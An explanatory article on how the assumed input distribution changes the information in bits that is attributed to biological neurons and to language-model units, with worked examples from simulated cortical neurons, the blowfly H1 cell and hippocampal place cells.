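# Bits per spike and bits per activation: how the assumed input distribution changes the information attributed to a neuron

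## What it means to say that a spike carries three bits

Neurons signal mostly with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and differ little from one another in height or width. A neuron therefore conveys information about the world mainly through whether and when it fires. Neuroscientists measure this information using information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. They often state the result in bits per spike, the average amount of information that one of the cell's spikes carries about the stimulus. The stimulus may be a sound, a moving pattern or an injected current.

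To calculate how many bits a spike carries, a researcher has to assume a probability for every stimulus that might have occurred. Changing those probabilities can change the result for the same cell from one bit per spike to ten. For decades this mattered mainly to people who record from animals, but it now also matters to people who study language models, because some of them have begun to count the bits that a model's internal components carry about the text. In that work, the assumed probabilities come from the text the researcher runs the model on.

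### Entropy and mutual information

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) describes entropy, the measure of uncertainty, as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the value of a variable. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal one of four pictures, A, B, C or D, each with probability 1/4. Two questions are always enough to identify the picture, so the entropy of the stimulus is 2 bits.

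When the outcomes are not equally likely, an outcome with probability P counts for log₂(1/P) bits, and the entropy is the average of these values, each weighted by how often the outcome occurs:

H(S) = Σ_s P(s) log₂[1/P(s)]

A rare outcome is very informative when it happens but adds little to the average information, because it is rare. Reinagel's *Information theory in the brain* illustrates this with two weighted coins that each come up heads 95% of the time. Getting two tails has a probability of 1/400 and carries 8.6 bits, but the entropy of the pair is only about 0.6 bits, compared with 2 bits for two fair coins.

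Now let the experimenter record from a cell that fires one spike whenever picture A appears and stays silent for the other three. After a spike, the experimenter knows that the picture was A, and all 2 bits of uncertainty are gone. After a silence, three pictures remain possible, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the silence removed 0.42. Spikes follow a quarter of the presentations and silences the rest, and the average reduction is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42, or 0.81 bits. This average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another is the mutual information of the two. For stimuli s and responses r, the general formula is

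I(S;R) = Σ_s Σ_r P(s) P(r|s) log₂[P(r|s)/P(r)]

The term P(r|s), called the response model below, is the probability of each response given each stimulus, and it describes the cell. P(s) is the prior, the probability distribution over stimuli that the calculation assumes, and it describes the experiment or the animal's surroundings. The prior enters the formula both as the weight of each stimulus and through P(r), the overall probability of a response, because P(r) = Σ_s P(s) P(r|s). The logarithm compares how often the cell fires for one picture with how often it fires on average across the pictures in the experiment. Changing the mix of pictures therefore changes both the weight of each term and the logarithm inside it.

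The range is the set of stimuli to which the prior gives nonzero probability. If the experimenter shows only picture A, the cell fires every time, so P(r|s) equals P(r) and the logarithm and the information are both zero, although the cell has not changed. Timme and Lapish therefore warn experimenters to vary their stimuli enough to produce a range of responses. A spike carries 1 bit if A and B are the only pictures and are equally likely, and 3 bits if there are eight equally likely pictures and the cell still fires only for A. In the simplest case, then, "three bits per spike" means that the spike singles out one of eight alternatives that were equally likely beforehand.

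Real neurons are less reliable. If the cell fires for A on 80% of presentations and for each of the other three on 10%, the mutual information under the original four-picture prior drops from 0.81 to 0.32 bits. The network simulation study *Self-Organized Structuring of Recurrent Neuronal Networks for Reliable Information Transmission* applies the same calculation to five stimuli and records only whether a neuron fires within 2.5 milliseconds of each. Such a binary response can carry at most 1 bit, and only if the neuron fires in half of the cases. A neuron that always fires for one of five equally likely stimuli and never for the others carries 0.72 bits.

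### Bits per second, bits per spike and channel capacity

The 0.81 bits in the example are for one presentation of a picture. If the experimenter shows ten pictures a second, the cell's information rate is 8.1 bits per second. For a language model, the natural counterpart of this rate is bits per token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

Information per event is a different quantity, where an event here is one spike. A spike from the reliable cell carries 2 bits because it narrows four equally likely pictures down to one. Brenner, Strong and colleagues derive a general formula for any kind of event in *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*. The formula compares the firing rate for each stimulus with the average rate and weights the stimuli by their prior probabilities.

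Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any permitted prior can give for a fixed response model. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton, 2018) compares it to the top speed marked on a car's speedometer, which the driver will probably never reach but which indicates what the car can do.

Changing only the prior leaves the capacity the same but can move bits per spike and bits per presentation in opposite directions. In the table, picture A becomes rarer while B, C and D share the remaining probability equally. The last column gives the bits per spike for the unreliable cell, with its 80% and 10% chances of firing.

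| Probability of picture A | Reliable cell: bits per spike | Reliable cell: bits per presentation | Unreliable cell: bits per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 1/1024 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the reliable cell's preferred picture is rarer, each spike carries more information, but the average presentation carries less. A spike that identifies a one-in-a-thousand picture carries about 10 bits, but it occurs on average only once in a thousand presentations. The cell reaches its capacity of 1 bit per presentation when A appears half the time, and each spike then carries only 1 bit. Someone could therefore make the cell look more informative by choosing which measure and prior to report.

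As A becomes rarer, the unreliable cell's bits per spike rise at first and then fall, because most of its spikes become false alarms. Rarity raises the figure only while a spike remains a reliable sign of A. When A appears once in 1,024 presentations, fewer than one spike in a hundred is a response to A, so a spike provides little evidence that A appeared.

Bits per spike also has more than one definition. The values in the table follow Brenner and colleagues. When A has probability 1/8, a spike of the reliable cell makes A eight times as probable as before, and log₂ 8 is 3. A second method subtracts the entropy of the stimulus after the spike from its entropy before. With A at 1/8 and the others at 7/24 each, the entropy is 1.93 bits before the spike and zero after it, so this method gives 1.93 bits. Averaged over spikes and silences, the two methods give the same mutual information, but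 they divide it differently between spikes and silences. A third method divides the information rate by the firing rate. In the original four-picture experiment, this gives 0.81 ÷ 0.25, or about 3.2 bits per spike instead of 2, because it also counts the information conveyed by silences. This discrepancy disappears when a researcher cuts recordings into very short time bins, because an empty bin then conveys almost nothing.

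Multiplying bits per spike by the firing rate does not always give the information rate of the whole spike train. Brenner and colleagues measured 1.53 bits per spike in a motion-sensitive fly neuron that fired 37 times a second. If each spike contributed independently, the spike train would have carried 56 bits per second. It carried 75, because some pairs of spikes conveyed more information together than the sum of what each spike conveyed alone.

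Using capacity removes the choice of a prior, but the result still depends on the range and on what counts as a response. McDonnell and colleagues computed capacity for a model neuron, restricting the range by keeping the average interval between spikes within fixed limits. The capacity was 34.68 bits per second when they took the length of each interval as the response, and 44.95 bits per second when they took the number of spikes in a time window.

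### From a theoretical limit to recordings

The idea of counting bits per spike is almost as old as information theory. In 1952 MacKay and McCulloch, in *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link*, asked how much information a single connection between neurons could transmit at most. They worked from known timings, without measurements of stimulus and response. A neuron needs at least a millisecond between spikes, and the delay across a synapse varies by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

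If such a connection worked like a digital circuit, with a spike or no spike in every one-millisecond slot, it could carry 1,000 bits per second. MacKay and McCulloch considered using the length of the interval between spikes to carry the message instead. If the intervals range from 1 to 2 milliseconds and a receiver can distinguish steps of 0.05 milliseconds, there are 20 possible intervals. Each spike then carries log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, which at about 670 spikes a second comes to some 2,900 bits per second. They also considered a more ordinary firing rate of 50 spikes a second, with intervals from 4 to 36 milliseconds. This gives 640 possible intervals and 9.3 bits per spike, but just under 500 bits per second. Changing only the range of allowed intervals therefore more than doubled the bits per spike and reduced the bits per second to about a sixth.

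Both figures rest on a prior that is easy to miss. MacKay and McCulloch treated all the intervals as equally likely and explicitly set aside unequal probabilities, which could only lower the average information per signal. For a given set of intervals, equal probabilities do give the most bits per spike, but a code can carry slightly more bits per second by favouring short intervals, because they take less time.

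The 1952 paper attaches little significance to its exact figures. Sayood (2018), in *Information Theory and Cognition*, credits it with the view that the nervous system "ought" to use intervals as its code, but the paper expressly declines to draw that conclusion. It argues only that efficiency gives no reason to prefer the digital scheme. Sayood also reviews later estimates of a neuron's capacity, which range from 3 bits per second for touch-sensitive nerve fibres to about 4,000 for an upper bound on interval coding. Between these are estimates of 12 for a code that controls muscle by firing frequency and 15 to 50 for a model with randomly varying intervals. The estimates concern different cells, but much of the difference also comes from the code each one assumes.

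From the late 1980s onwards, researchers estimated the information from recordings. *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* describes a method that needs no theory of what the spikes stand for. The experimenter measures the entropy, or variability, of the spike train during a long, changing stimulus, then subtracts the entropy that remains when the same stimulus is repeated. By this method, a motion-sensitive fly neuron carried up to 90 bits per second, within a factor of two of the limit set by the entropy of its spike train. *Thinking about the brain* connects this result with MacKay and McCulloch's. Finer timing always adds capacity, and the experimental question is how much of that capacity the cell uses. The fly neuron used about half. By the end of the 1990s, recordings from the sensory neurons of insects, amphibians and monkeys had mostly given values between half a bit and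 about three bits per spike. Each value is specific to the stimuli used in the experiment.

### Units inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. At every position it holds a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. In the common design, each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and neurons. An artificial neuron multiplies the numbers at its position by fixed weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, is a number on a continuous scale, whereas a biological neuron either spikes or does not.

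Many artificial neurons respond to a mixture of apparently unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of a layer. It learns to rebuild them from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero on any given token. Each entry in this list is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts this approach recovers. Researchers disagree about whether the extra step is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that plain neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace how a model arrives at its outputs. A bit count could be given for a neuron, a feature or an attention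 head, and "unit" refers to any of the three.

Such units are of interest because engineers know the arithmetic of every neuron in a trained model exactly, yet cannot explain why it produces the behaviour they observe. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this gap to the one in neuroscience. The gap makes failures hard to diagnose and a model hard to certify as safe. Knowing what a unit's activation conveys to the later layers, and how precisely, would give researchers a basis for the larger explanation. Bits are attractive here because they put all units on one scale, but they measure only how closely two things vary together. Reinagel points out that a randomly flickering screen has more entropy than a real scene, even though the flicker is meaningless. Similarly, a unit could carry many bits about the text that no later layer uses.

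To apply the vocabulary of spikes to a model, a researcher must choose a threshold and count each activation above it as an event. The unit's firing frequency is then the fraction of tokens on which its activation exceeds the threshold. The text up to the current token replaces the stimulus, and the prior is in practice the mix of text on which the researcher runs the model. That mix also determines the range. If it contains no computer code, code has a probability of zero. A neuron that responds only to code would then never cross the threshold and would be measured at zero bits, like the four-picture cell in an experiment that leaves out picture A.

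## A simulated cortical neuron tested under three priors

A simulated neuron is useful for testing the effect of a prior because a researcher can repeat the same input a thousand times and switch each source of noise on or off. Singh and Levy (2017) used one in *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* to estimate how many bits a spike carries in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. They did not know how often a real cortical neuron receives each strength of input, so they calculated the estimate under three priors. The results ranged only from 2.77 to 3.00 bits per spike, but the three priors were also very similar.

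### The simulated cell and its noise

Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and layer V is one of its six layers. Singh and Levy call their cell a "consensus" neuron because several laboratories use the same reconstructed cell shape, and many of them also use the same ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current across the membrane. The model as first published always produced a spike at the same moment when given the same input, but Singh and Levy's version has sodium channels that open and close at random, as real ones do.

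The input consists of synaptic events. In each event, a contact from another neuron lets current into the cell for 1.2 milliseconds. The events occur along the cell's main dendrite, the branch that collects its input, at random times and at an average rate λ (lambda). In each run, the events start with the cell at rest, and the run ends at the first spike. The time to that spike, T, stands in for the interval between two spikes in a working neuron. In the terms used earlier, λ is the stimulus and T is the response.

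Stronger input makes the cell fire sooner. One divided by the average time to the spike, in milliseconds, is close to a linear function of the input rate, 0.0028λ − 0.09, where λ is in events per millisecond. The linearity is unexpected because the cell's membrane leaks current and its channels respond to voltage in a strongly nonlinear way. At 55.8 events per millisecond, the formula predicts a spike after about 15 milliseconds, and the average over 1,000 simulated runs was 14.46 milliseconds.

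At that rate, the variance across individual runs is 1.25 ms², a standard deviation of about 1.1 ms. Nearly all of it comes from the random arrival of synaptic events. When Singh and Levy replaced the events with a steady current that fired the cell after a similar delay, leaving the channels as the only source of randomness, the variance fell to 0.022 ms². Thermal noise contributed even less than the channels.

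Most of the "noise" is therefore in the input. The cell receives a particular sequence of events, but the calculation measures only information about their underlying average rate. If the input variable were the strength of a steady current, the spread of spike times would be about 7.5 times narrower. Over a comparable range, that would add log₂ 7.5, or nearly 3 bits, to the information per spike, so the choice of input variable can affect the result as much as the cell does.

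### From spike times to bits

The calculation needs the probability of every possible spike time at every rate. Singh and Levy found that an inverse Gaussian distribution fits their simulated times well. This distribution describes how long a quantity that drifts upwards at a steady average speed, with random jolts on the way, takes to reach a fixed level for the first time. A neuron that simply adds up its inputs until it reaches a firing threshold would behave in this way. The density is

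P(t|λ) = √[ρ / (2πt³)] × exp[−ρ(t − μ)² / (2μ²t)]

Here t is a particular time to the spike, μ is the average time at rate λ, and ρ is a shape parameter equal to μ³ divided by the variance. Both μ and ρ depend on λ. At 55.8 events per millisecond, ρ is 14.46³ ÷ 1.25, or about 2,400 milliseconds. A larger ρ at the same average means the times vary less. This density is the response model, which stays fixed while the prior changes.

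The prior P(λ) enters next. Averaging the response model over all the rates gives the overall probability of a spike time:

P(t) = ∫ P(t|λ) P(λ) dλ, with λ running from 32.8 to 83.3 events per millisecond

The mutual information is then

I(Λ;T) = ∫ P(λ) { ∫ P(t|λ) log₂[P(t|λ) / P(t)] dt } dλ

Λ is the rate as a random variable, and λ is one of its values. The outer integral covers the same range of rates as before, and the inner one covers all positive times. This is the formula from the four-picture experiment with integrals in place of sums. Every run ends in exactly one spike, so none of the information comes from silences, and the mutual information equals the average number of bits per spike.

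For example, at a rate of 55.8, a spike at the average time of 14.46 milliseconds has a probability density of about 0.36 per millisecond. If all rates in the range are equally likely, the density at that time, averaged over the range, is about 0.034. The ratio is a little over 10, and its logarithm is 3.4 bits. Spikes that come earlier or later than average are weaker evidence for this rate, so the inner integral, which averages over all spike times, is lower, at about 2.7 bits. The outer integral averages the results over all rates, weighted by the prior.

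Singh and Levy replaced the integrals with sums, using steps of 0.1 events per millisecond for the rate and 0.05 milliseconds for the time. Halving the steps did not change the result, so the uncertainty does not come from this approximation.

### Three priors and several ranges

Singh and Levy considered a neuron in the visual cortex while the eye rests on one part of a scene. Most such neurons fire well below their maximum most of the time, and a few briefly receive an input close to the one they respond to best. Two of the priors therefore make low rates more probable than high ones, while the uniform prior makes all rates equally probable.

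| Prior | Density between 32.8 and 83.3 | Average rate (events per ms) | Probability in the lower half of the range | Bits per spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/λ | 1.07/λ | 54.2 | 61% | 3.00 |
| Uniform | 0.020 | 58.1 | 50% | 2.77 |
| Truncated exponential | exp(−λ/100)/28.59 | 55.9 | 56% | 2.99 |

The largest difference is 0.23 bits, or about 8%.

Singh and Levy also varied the range of rates. Raising the maximum rate by 20% increased the information from 3.00 to 3.08 bits, and lowering it by 25% reduced the information by 4%. Extending the lower end of the range had a larger effect. Their simulations covered intervals up to roughly 48 milliseconds, but a pyramidal neuron that fires fewer than ten times a second often has intervals longer than 100 milliseconds. So they extended the range to rates low enough to give intervals of 200 milliseconds, which increased the information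 by about 20%.

The 3.00 bits already appear to include that increase. A straight line whose slope and intercept match Singh and Levy's to within rounding gives an average interval of about 200 milliseconds at 32.8 events per millisecond. The rates they simulated would then give about 2.5 bits, and the remaining half a bit comes from extrapolation. The change of range therefore has a larger effect than any change of prior in the table.

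The two ends differ because the time to a spike does not change linearly with the rate. Near the top of the range, the cell fires after about 7 milliseconds, and a large increase in the rate brings the spike forward by only a millisecond or two. Near the bottom, a small decrease delays the spike greatly. Rates below about 38 events per millisecond make up a ninth of the range, but they account for all the average intervals between 48 and 200 milliseconds.

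For this region Singh and Levy also had to assume how much the spike times scatter, so they used the largest variance they had observed, 18.57 ms², for every longer interval. But in the simulations the scatter grew with the interval, and it probably continues to grow. If the standard deviation kept rising in proportion to the average interval, the 3.00 bits would fall by about 0.1.

Their other caveats could raise or lower the estimated bits per spike. The model has no inhibition, which is input from other neurons that works against firing. With inhibition, the cell would need more excitatory events to reach its threshold, so the randomness in their arrival would average out better. Singh and Levy estimate that needing four times as many events would add about 1 bit per spike, as expected if the relative scatter halves. A neuron with more kinds of ion channel might also respond over a wider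 range.

The calculation assumes that the input rates producing successive spikes are independent. If the rate tends to stay the same from one spike to the next, later spikes repeat some of the information in earlier ones, and the estimate of 3 bits per spike is too high.

### Why the three priors give nearly the same figure

When each response determines the input fairly precisely, a simpler formula, published by Nicolas Brunel and Jean-Pierre Nadal in 1998, can replace the double integral. It uses Fisher information, J(λ), which measures how sharply the distribution of responses changes when the input changes slightly. The standard error of an estimate of the rate from a single spike is roughly 1/√J. Around 55.8 events per millisecond, a change of 1 in the rate shifts the average spike time by about 0.59 milliseconds, and spike times scatter by 1.1 milliseconds. One spike therefore determines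 the rate to within about 1.9 events per millisecond, in a range 50.5 wide.

The approximation is

I ≈ log₂[ ∫ √J(λ) dλ / √(2πe) ] − D(P‖P_J)

The integral of √J roughly counts how many distinguishable steps fit into the range. P_J is the prior proportional to √J, which gives more probability to rates that the cell signals precisely. D is the divergence of the assumed prior P from P_J, the average of log₂[P(λ)/P_J(λ)] under P. It is zero when the priors are identical and grows as they differ more.

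Only the divergence depends on the prior. The first term, which is the channel capacity under this approximation, depends on the response model and the range. Switching between two priors therefore changes the result by the difference between their divergences from P_J.

Singh and Levy's published numbers are enough for a rough version of this calculation. If the standard deviation of the spike time is 8.5% of the average spike time for averages up to 48 milliseconds, and 4.3 milliseconds for longer ones, the first term is 3.8 bits. The divergences are about 0.7 bits for the 1/λ prior, 1.0 for the uniform prior and 0.85 for the truncated exponential. Subtracting them from the first term leaves 3.1, 2.8 and 3.0 bits, within about 0.1 of the values from the full calculation. The same approximation is also close to the results of both tests at the top of the range.

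All three priors are some distance from P_J, which would put about 60% of its probability on the lowest ninth of the range. The distances are similar because the priors are close to one another. Their average rates are 54.2, 58.1 and 55.9 events per millisecond, and at 55.8, near the middle of the range, their densities differ by only about 4%. Even the two least alike, the 1/λ and uniform priors, diverge by only 0.05 bits. The information changes by more than 0.05 bits because the priors differ most at low rates, where the cell is most precise.

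The approximation also gives a rough idea of how much the independence assumption could matter. Singh and Levy suppose that the input to their neuron changes fewer than ten times a second, but under the 1/λ prior the average interval between spikes is only about 30 milliseconds, so three or more spikes would often share the same rate. Three such spikes determine the rate only √3 times as precisely as one. The second and third together therefore add only ½ log₂ 3, or 0.8 bits, to the 3.0 bits from the first, and the average falls to about 1.3 bits per spike. A prior over sequences of rates can more than halve the figure, even when the prior for each single interval stays the same.

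### A prior concentrated on one rate

A less even prior over single intervals reduces the figure further for the same cell and range. Suppose the input has one particular rate 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time its rate is distributed across the range in proportion to 1/λ. A spike can then indicate whether the rate is the usual one and, if not, which other rate it is.

Let Z record whether the rate is the usual one. Knowing λ also settles Z, so the information divides exactly into two parts:

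I(Λ;T) = I(Z;T) + I(Λ;T|Z)

The information about Z cannot exceed the entropy of Z:

H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.47 bits

The remaining part is zero when the rate is the usual one, because there is nothing more to learn. In the other 10% of cases it is 3.00 bits, by Singh and Levy's calculation. The total is therefore at least 0.1 × 3.00, or 0.30 bits per spike, and at most 0.47 + 0.30, or 0.77 bits per spike, which is about a quarter of the published figure. If the rate differs from the usual one only 1% of the time, the upper limit falls to 0.11 bits.

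This prior is artificial, but its average firing rate is closer to that of the neuron Singh and Levy describe. They put the average activity of a cortical pyramidal neuron below 10 spikes a second. The 30-millisecond average interval under their 1/λ prior corresponds to about 33 spikes a second, and the uniform prior gives about 42. If the usual rate in the concentrated prior is one that produces a spike after 120 milliseconds, the overall average interval is about 111 milliseconds, or 9 spikes a second.

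A low firing rate does not by itself reduce the information per spike. If the average interval were equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 200 milliseconds, the neuron would fire about 8 times a second. The small-noise approximation would then give about 3.1 bits per spike with Singh and Levy's fixed variance, or about 1.9 if the scatter kept growing with the interval. The 0.77-bit limit comes from concentrating the probability on one value. Choosing between these priors would require measuring how the input to a working neuron varies.

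Singh and Levy's comparison therefore supports only the claim that, for this response model, smooth priors that cover the whole range fairly evenly give about 3 bits per spike, and the exact slope of the prior matters little. It does not show that a cortical neuron in a living brain conveys 3 bits per spike, or that the figure would hold under a prior of a different shape. Singh and Levy note that their estimate agrees with an earlier one of about 3 bits for a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. They call the agreement "perhaps surprisingly" close, given that the fly's input changed much faster. But different cells under different priors can give the same number by coincidence, so the match adds little support.

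### Where a factor of two matters little

This much uncertainty is acceptable for some uses of the figure. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Researchers measure a neuron's efficiency by dividing the energy it uses by the bits it handles and comparing the result with this limit.

In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) calculated that recharging a neuron's membrane from about −66 to −50 millivolts after each spike takes about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Assuming 6 bits per spike, they got 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, which they put at 17 million times the thermal minimum. With 3 bits per spike the ratio doubles to 34 million, and with 0.77 bits it is about 130 million. By their own account, leaving out inhibition and leakage made the energy estimate about 100 times too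 low, a much larger effect than any of these changes in bits per spike.

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, extended this approach to the whole cortex. They separated the energy neurons use to combine inputs, which they called computation, from the energy used to send signals to one another. They estimated 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times as much for communication. Their revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), gives 0.1 watts and 3.5 watts. Both versions estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy per bit. The twofold change in estimated power did not alter this comparison, and a twofold error in the number of bits would not alter it either.

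The revised version also compares two much closer predictions of how many synaptic events a neuron needs in order to fire, 2,500 and 2,000. A factor-of-two error in either would be larger than the gap between them.

Even the 10⁸ can change with the definition of a bit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, a 2026 paper, puts the Landauer limit for the whole brain at 2.37 watts and the power the brain uses for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times the limit. It treats each new segment of a neuron's electrical waveform as the erasure of the previous one, and it describes the estimate as a rough reference. A limit of 2.37 watts implies about 8 × 10²⁰ erased bits per second, or about nine billion per second for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Levy and Calvert's 2020 estimate was a little over 7 bits per second for each cortical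 neuron.

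## A fly neuron and a frog's ear: one cell under different stimuli

A researcher can calculate the probability of every response of a simulated neuron to every input and then try different priors, as Singh and Levy did to reach about 3 bits per spike. Nobody has such a description of a neuron in a living animal, so experimenters have to choose some stimuli, play them many times and count the spikes. The choice of stimuli changed the bits per spike by about 15% in one experiment on flies and more than fivefold in one on frogs. Living cells also adjust to the stimuli they receive, so changing the prior can change the response model too.

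### Deriving the formula for bits per event

In *Synergy in a Neural Code*, Brenner, Strong and colleagues (2000) derived the formula for information per event in two ways. Both start from the event rate r(t), the probability per unit of time that the event happens at time t while the animal watches a film. The event can be a single spike, two spikes a fixed interval apart, or simultaneous spikes in two cells. The average of r(t) over the film is r̄.

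One derivation concerns when the event happens. Suppose someone knows that the cell fired a spike during a film of length T, but not at what moment. Without knowledge of the film, every moment is equally likely, and the entropy of the spike time is log₂ T. Someone who knows the film, and how the cell usually responds to it, will expect the spike at moments when the rate is high:

P(t | film) = r(t) / (T r̄)

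The entropy of this distribution is log₂ T minus the average of [r(t)/r̄] log₂[r(t)/r̄] over the film. Subtracting it from the original entropy cancels log₂ T and leaves the information:

I = (1/T) ∫ [r(t)/r̄] log₂[r(t)/r̄] dt, with t running from 0 to T

If the cell fires at the same rate throughout, the ratio r(t)/r̄ is always 1 and the information is zero. If it fires steadily during a quarter of the film and is silent for the rest, the ratio is 4 whenever it fires, and each spike carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

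The other derivation concerns whether the event happens in one small time bin of width Δt. For stimulus s, the probability of an event in the bin is p(s) = r(s)Δt, and the average over stimuli is p̄ = r̄Δt. The mutual information between the stimulus and this yes-or-no response is

I_bin = Σ_s P(s) { p(s) log₂[p(s)/p̄] + [1 − p(s)] log₂[(1 − p(s))/(1 − p̄)] }

The part before the plus sign comes from events, and the part after it comes from empty bins. When every p(s) is small, the logarithm for empty bins is close to 1.44 × [p̄ − p(s)]. These differences are positive for some stimuli and negative for others, and they average to zero over the prior. What remains is of the order of p², which becomes negligible as the bin shrinks. Dividing the part from events by p̄, the average number of events per bin, gives

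I = Σ_s P(s) [r(s)/r̄] log₂[r(s)/r̄]

This is the same formula as before, with an average over stimuli in place of the average over time.

The probability of an event in a bin has to be small for every stimulus, not just on average. For example, the reliable four-picture cell always fires for picture A and never for the others. When A appears once in 1,024 presentations, the cell rarely fires and each spike carries 10 bits, but the full mutual information is 11.4 bits per spike because it also counts the silences. The gap stays at about 1.44 bits even if A becomes rarer. If the cell fired only 10% of the times A appeared, the gap would be less than 0.08 bits.

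An experimenter can meet the condition by using shorter bins in a continuous recording, but not with the pictures, because each presentation allows only one response.

### Two hours with a blowfly

Brenner and colleagues applied the formula to H1, a blowfly neuron that fires more when the scene moves horizontally in one direction and less when it moves in the other. They held the fly still with wax, recorded from H1 through a small hole in the back of its head, and showed it a pattern of about 30 vertical bars. Every 2 milliseconds, the pattern jumped sideways by a random distance of up to 0.47 degrees in either direction. They repeated the same 10 seconds of motion 360 times over two hours, alternating it with 10 seconds of new motion.

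This experiment gave 1.53 ± 0.05 bits per spike. A cell that fired steadily during 35% of the film and was silent for the rest would give the same value.

The whole spike train carried 75 bits per second, while its 37 spikes per second would have carried 56 if each had contributed independently. To explain the difference, Brenner and colleagues used pairs of spikes as events. Two spikes in quick succession carried up to about 130% more information than two separate spikes, or around 7 bits instead of 3. At somewhat longer separations a pair carried 10–20% less than two separate spikes, and beyond 30 to 40 milliseconds the two spikes contributed independently. Close pairs are rare, partly because a neuron needs time to recover after each spike, but a rare event is informative only if its timing also depends reliably on the film. From one repeat to the next, the two spikes of a close pair tended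 to shift together, so the interval between them varied much less than their individual arrival times.

The rate r(t) is estimated from a histogram of spikes over the repeats, and errors in it can raise or lower the calculated information. Wide time bins blur the peaks in the firing rate and lower the result. Narrow bins contain few spikes, so chance clusters look like responses to the film and raise the result. With 2-millisecond bins, a cell that fired at random 37 times a second, regardless of the film, would seem to carry about 1 bit per spike after 10 repeats and less than 0.03 bits per spike after 360.

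Brenner and colleagues therefore calculated the information for a series of bin widths, using all 360 repeats and then only 100, and extended the trend to a width of zero. They also kept the bins at 2 milliseconds and varied the number of repeats. The calculated information reached a stable value within the data they had.

Their last check was whether the 10-second film was long enough to represent the distribution from which they drew the motion. They cut the film into shorter segments and calculated the information for each. The results converged as the segments grew longer, and the scatter among segments shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of their length, as expected if 10 seconds is long enough. But the check covers only that distribution, and the margin of ±0.05 does not include uncertainty about whether another would have been a better choice.

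### The film is the prior

The method needs no theory of which features of the motion matter to the cell or what a spike represents. *Entropy and Shannon information*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Washington, notes that the formula does not depend explicitly on the stimulus. The prior affects the result through the average over time. Brenner and colleagues explain in their preprint that integrating over time amounts to sampling the distribution of stimuli. A velocity that takes up 5% of the film has a prior probability of 5%, and a velocity that never appears is outside the sampled range.

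An experimenter could raise H1's bits per spike by making the film longer. If another 10 seconds of motion, in the direction that inhibits H1, silenced the cell and left its responses to the original 10 seconds unchanged, the average rate would halve. The ratio r(t)/r̄ would then double whenever the cell fired, and each spike would carry 1 bit more, 2.53 instead of 1.53. Adding 90 seconds of silence instead of 10 would raise the figure to 4.85 bits. The information per second, counting each spike separately, would fall from 56 bits to 47 with 10 added seconds and to 18 with 90.

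Brenner and colleagues made a milder change by varying the contrast of the bars, which is how far the light and dark bars differ from the average brightness, as a fraction of that average. A spike carried 1.5 bits at a contrast of 0.1 and 1.3 bits at a contrast of 1, a difference of about four times the margin of error they reported for the single-spike figure. Contrast also strongly affected the firing rate, so the lower value at high contrast does not mean that the cell conveyed less information per second. The extra information in close pairs of spikes, as a fraction of what two separate spikes would carry, hardly changed, so this relative measure was less sensitive to contrast than the number of bits.

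In another experiment on H1, Strong and Koberle used a pattern that wandered less than a sixth as fast and measured 78 ± 5 bits per second, or 1.8 ± 0.1 bits per spike. They divided the information rate of the whole spike train by the firing rate. The same division in Brenner and colleagues' experiment gives 75 ÷ 37, or 2.0 bits. The values of 1.5 and 2.0 bits describe the same recording, so the difference between them comes entirely from the definition. The difference between 1.8 and 2.0 could come from the stimulus, the individual fly or the time resolution. *Thinking about the brain* gives a range of 1 to 2 bits for the information in a single H1 spike, depending on the details of the stimuli.

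Brenner and colleagues describe their numbers as specific to the cell and the stimuli they used, and claim generality only for the method. A reader who sees only "1.53 bits per spike" could easily mistake it for a property of the cell alone.

### Place cells, where the animal sets the prior

In some experiments nobody chooses the prior in advance. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues (1993), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, used the same formula seven years earlier for place cells. These are neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. The stimulus is the rat's location x, and the prior p(x) is the probability of finding the rat there, which the experimenter estimates from the share of time it spends in each place:

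Bits per spike = ∫ p(x) [λ(x)/λ̄] log₂[λ(x)/λ̄] dx

Here λ(x) is the firing rate at location x and λ̄ is the overall average. (In the previous section, λ stood for the rate of input to a neuron.) Skaggs and colleagues imagine a cell that fires steadily on the left half of a platform and nowhere else. If the rat spends half its time there, a spike gives 1 bit about the rat's location. A cell that fires only in one quarter of the platform gives 2 bits per spike.

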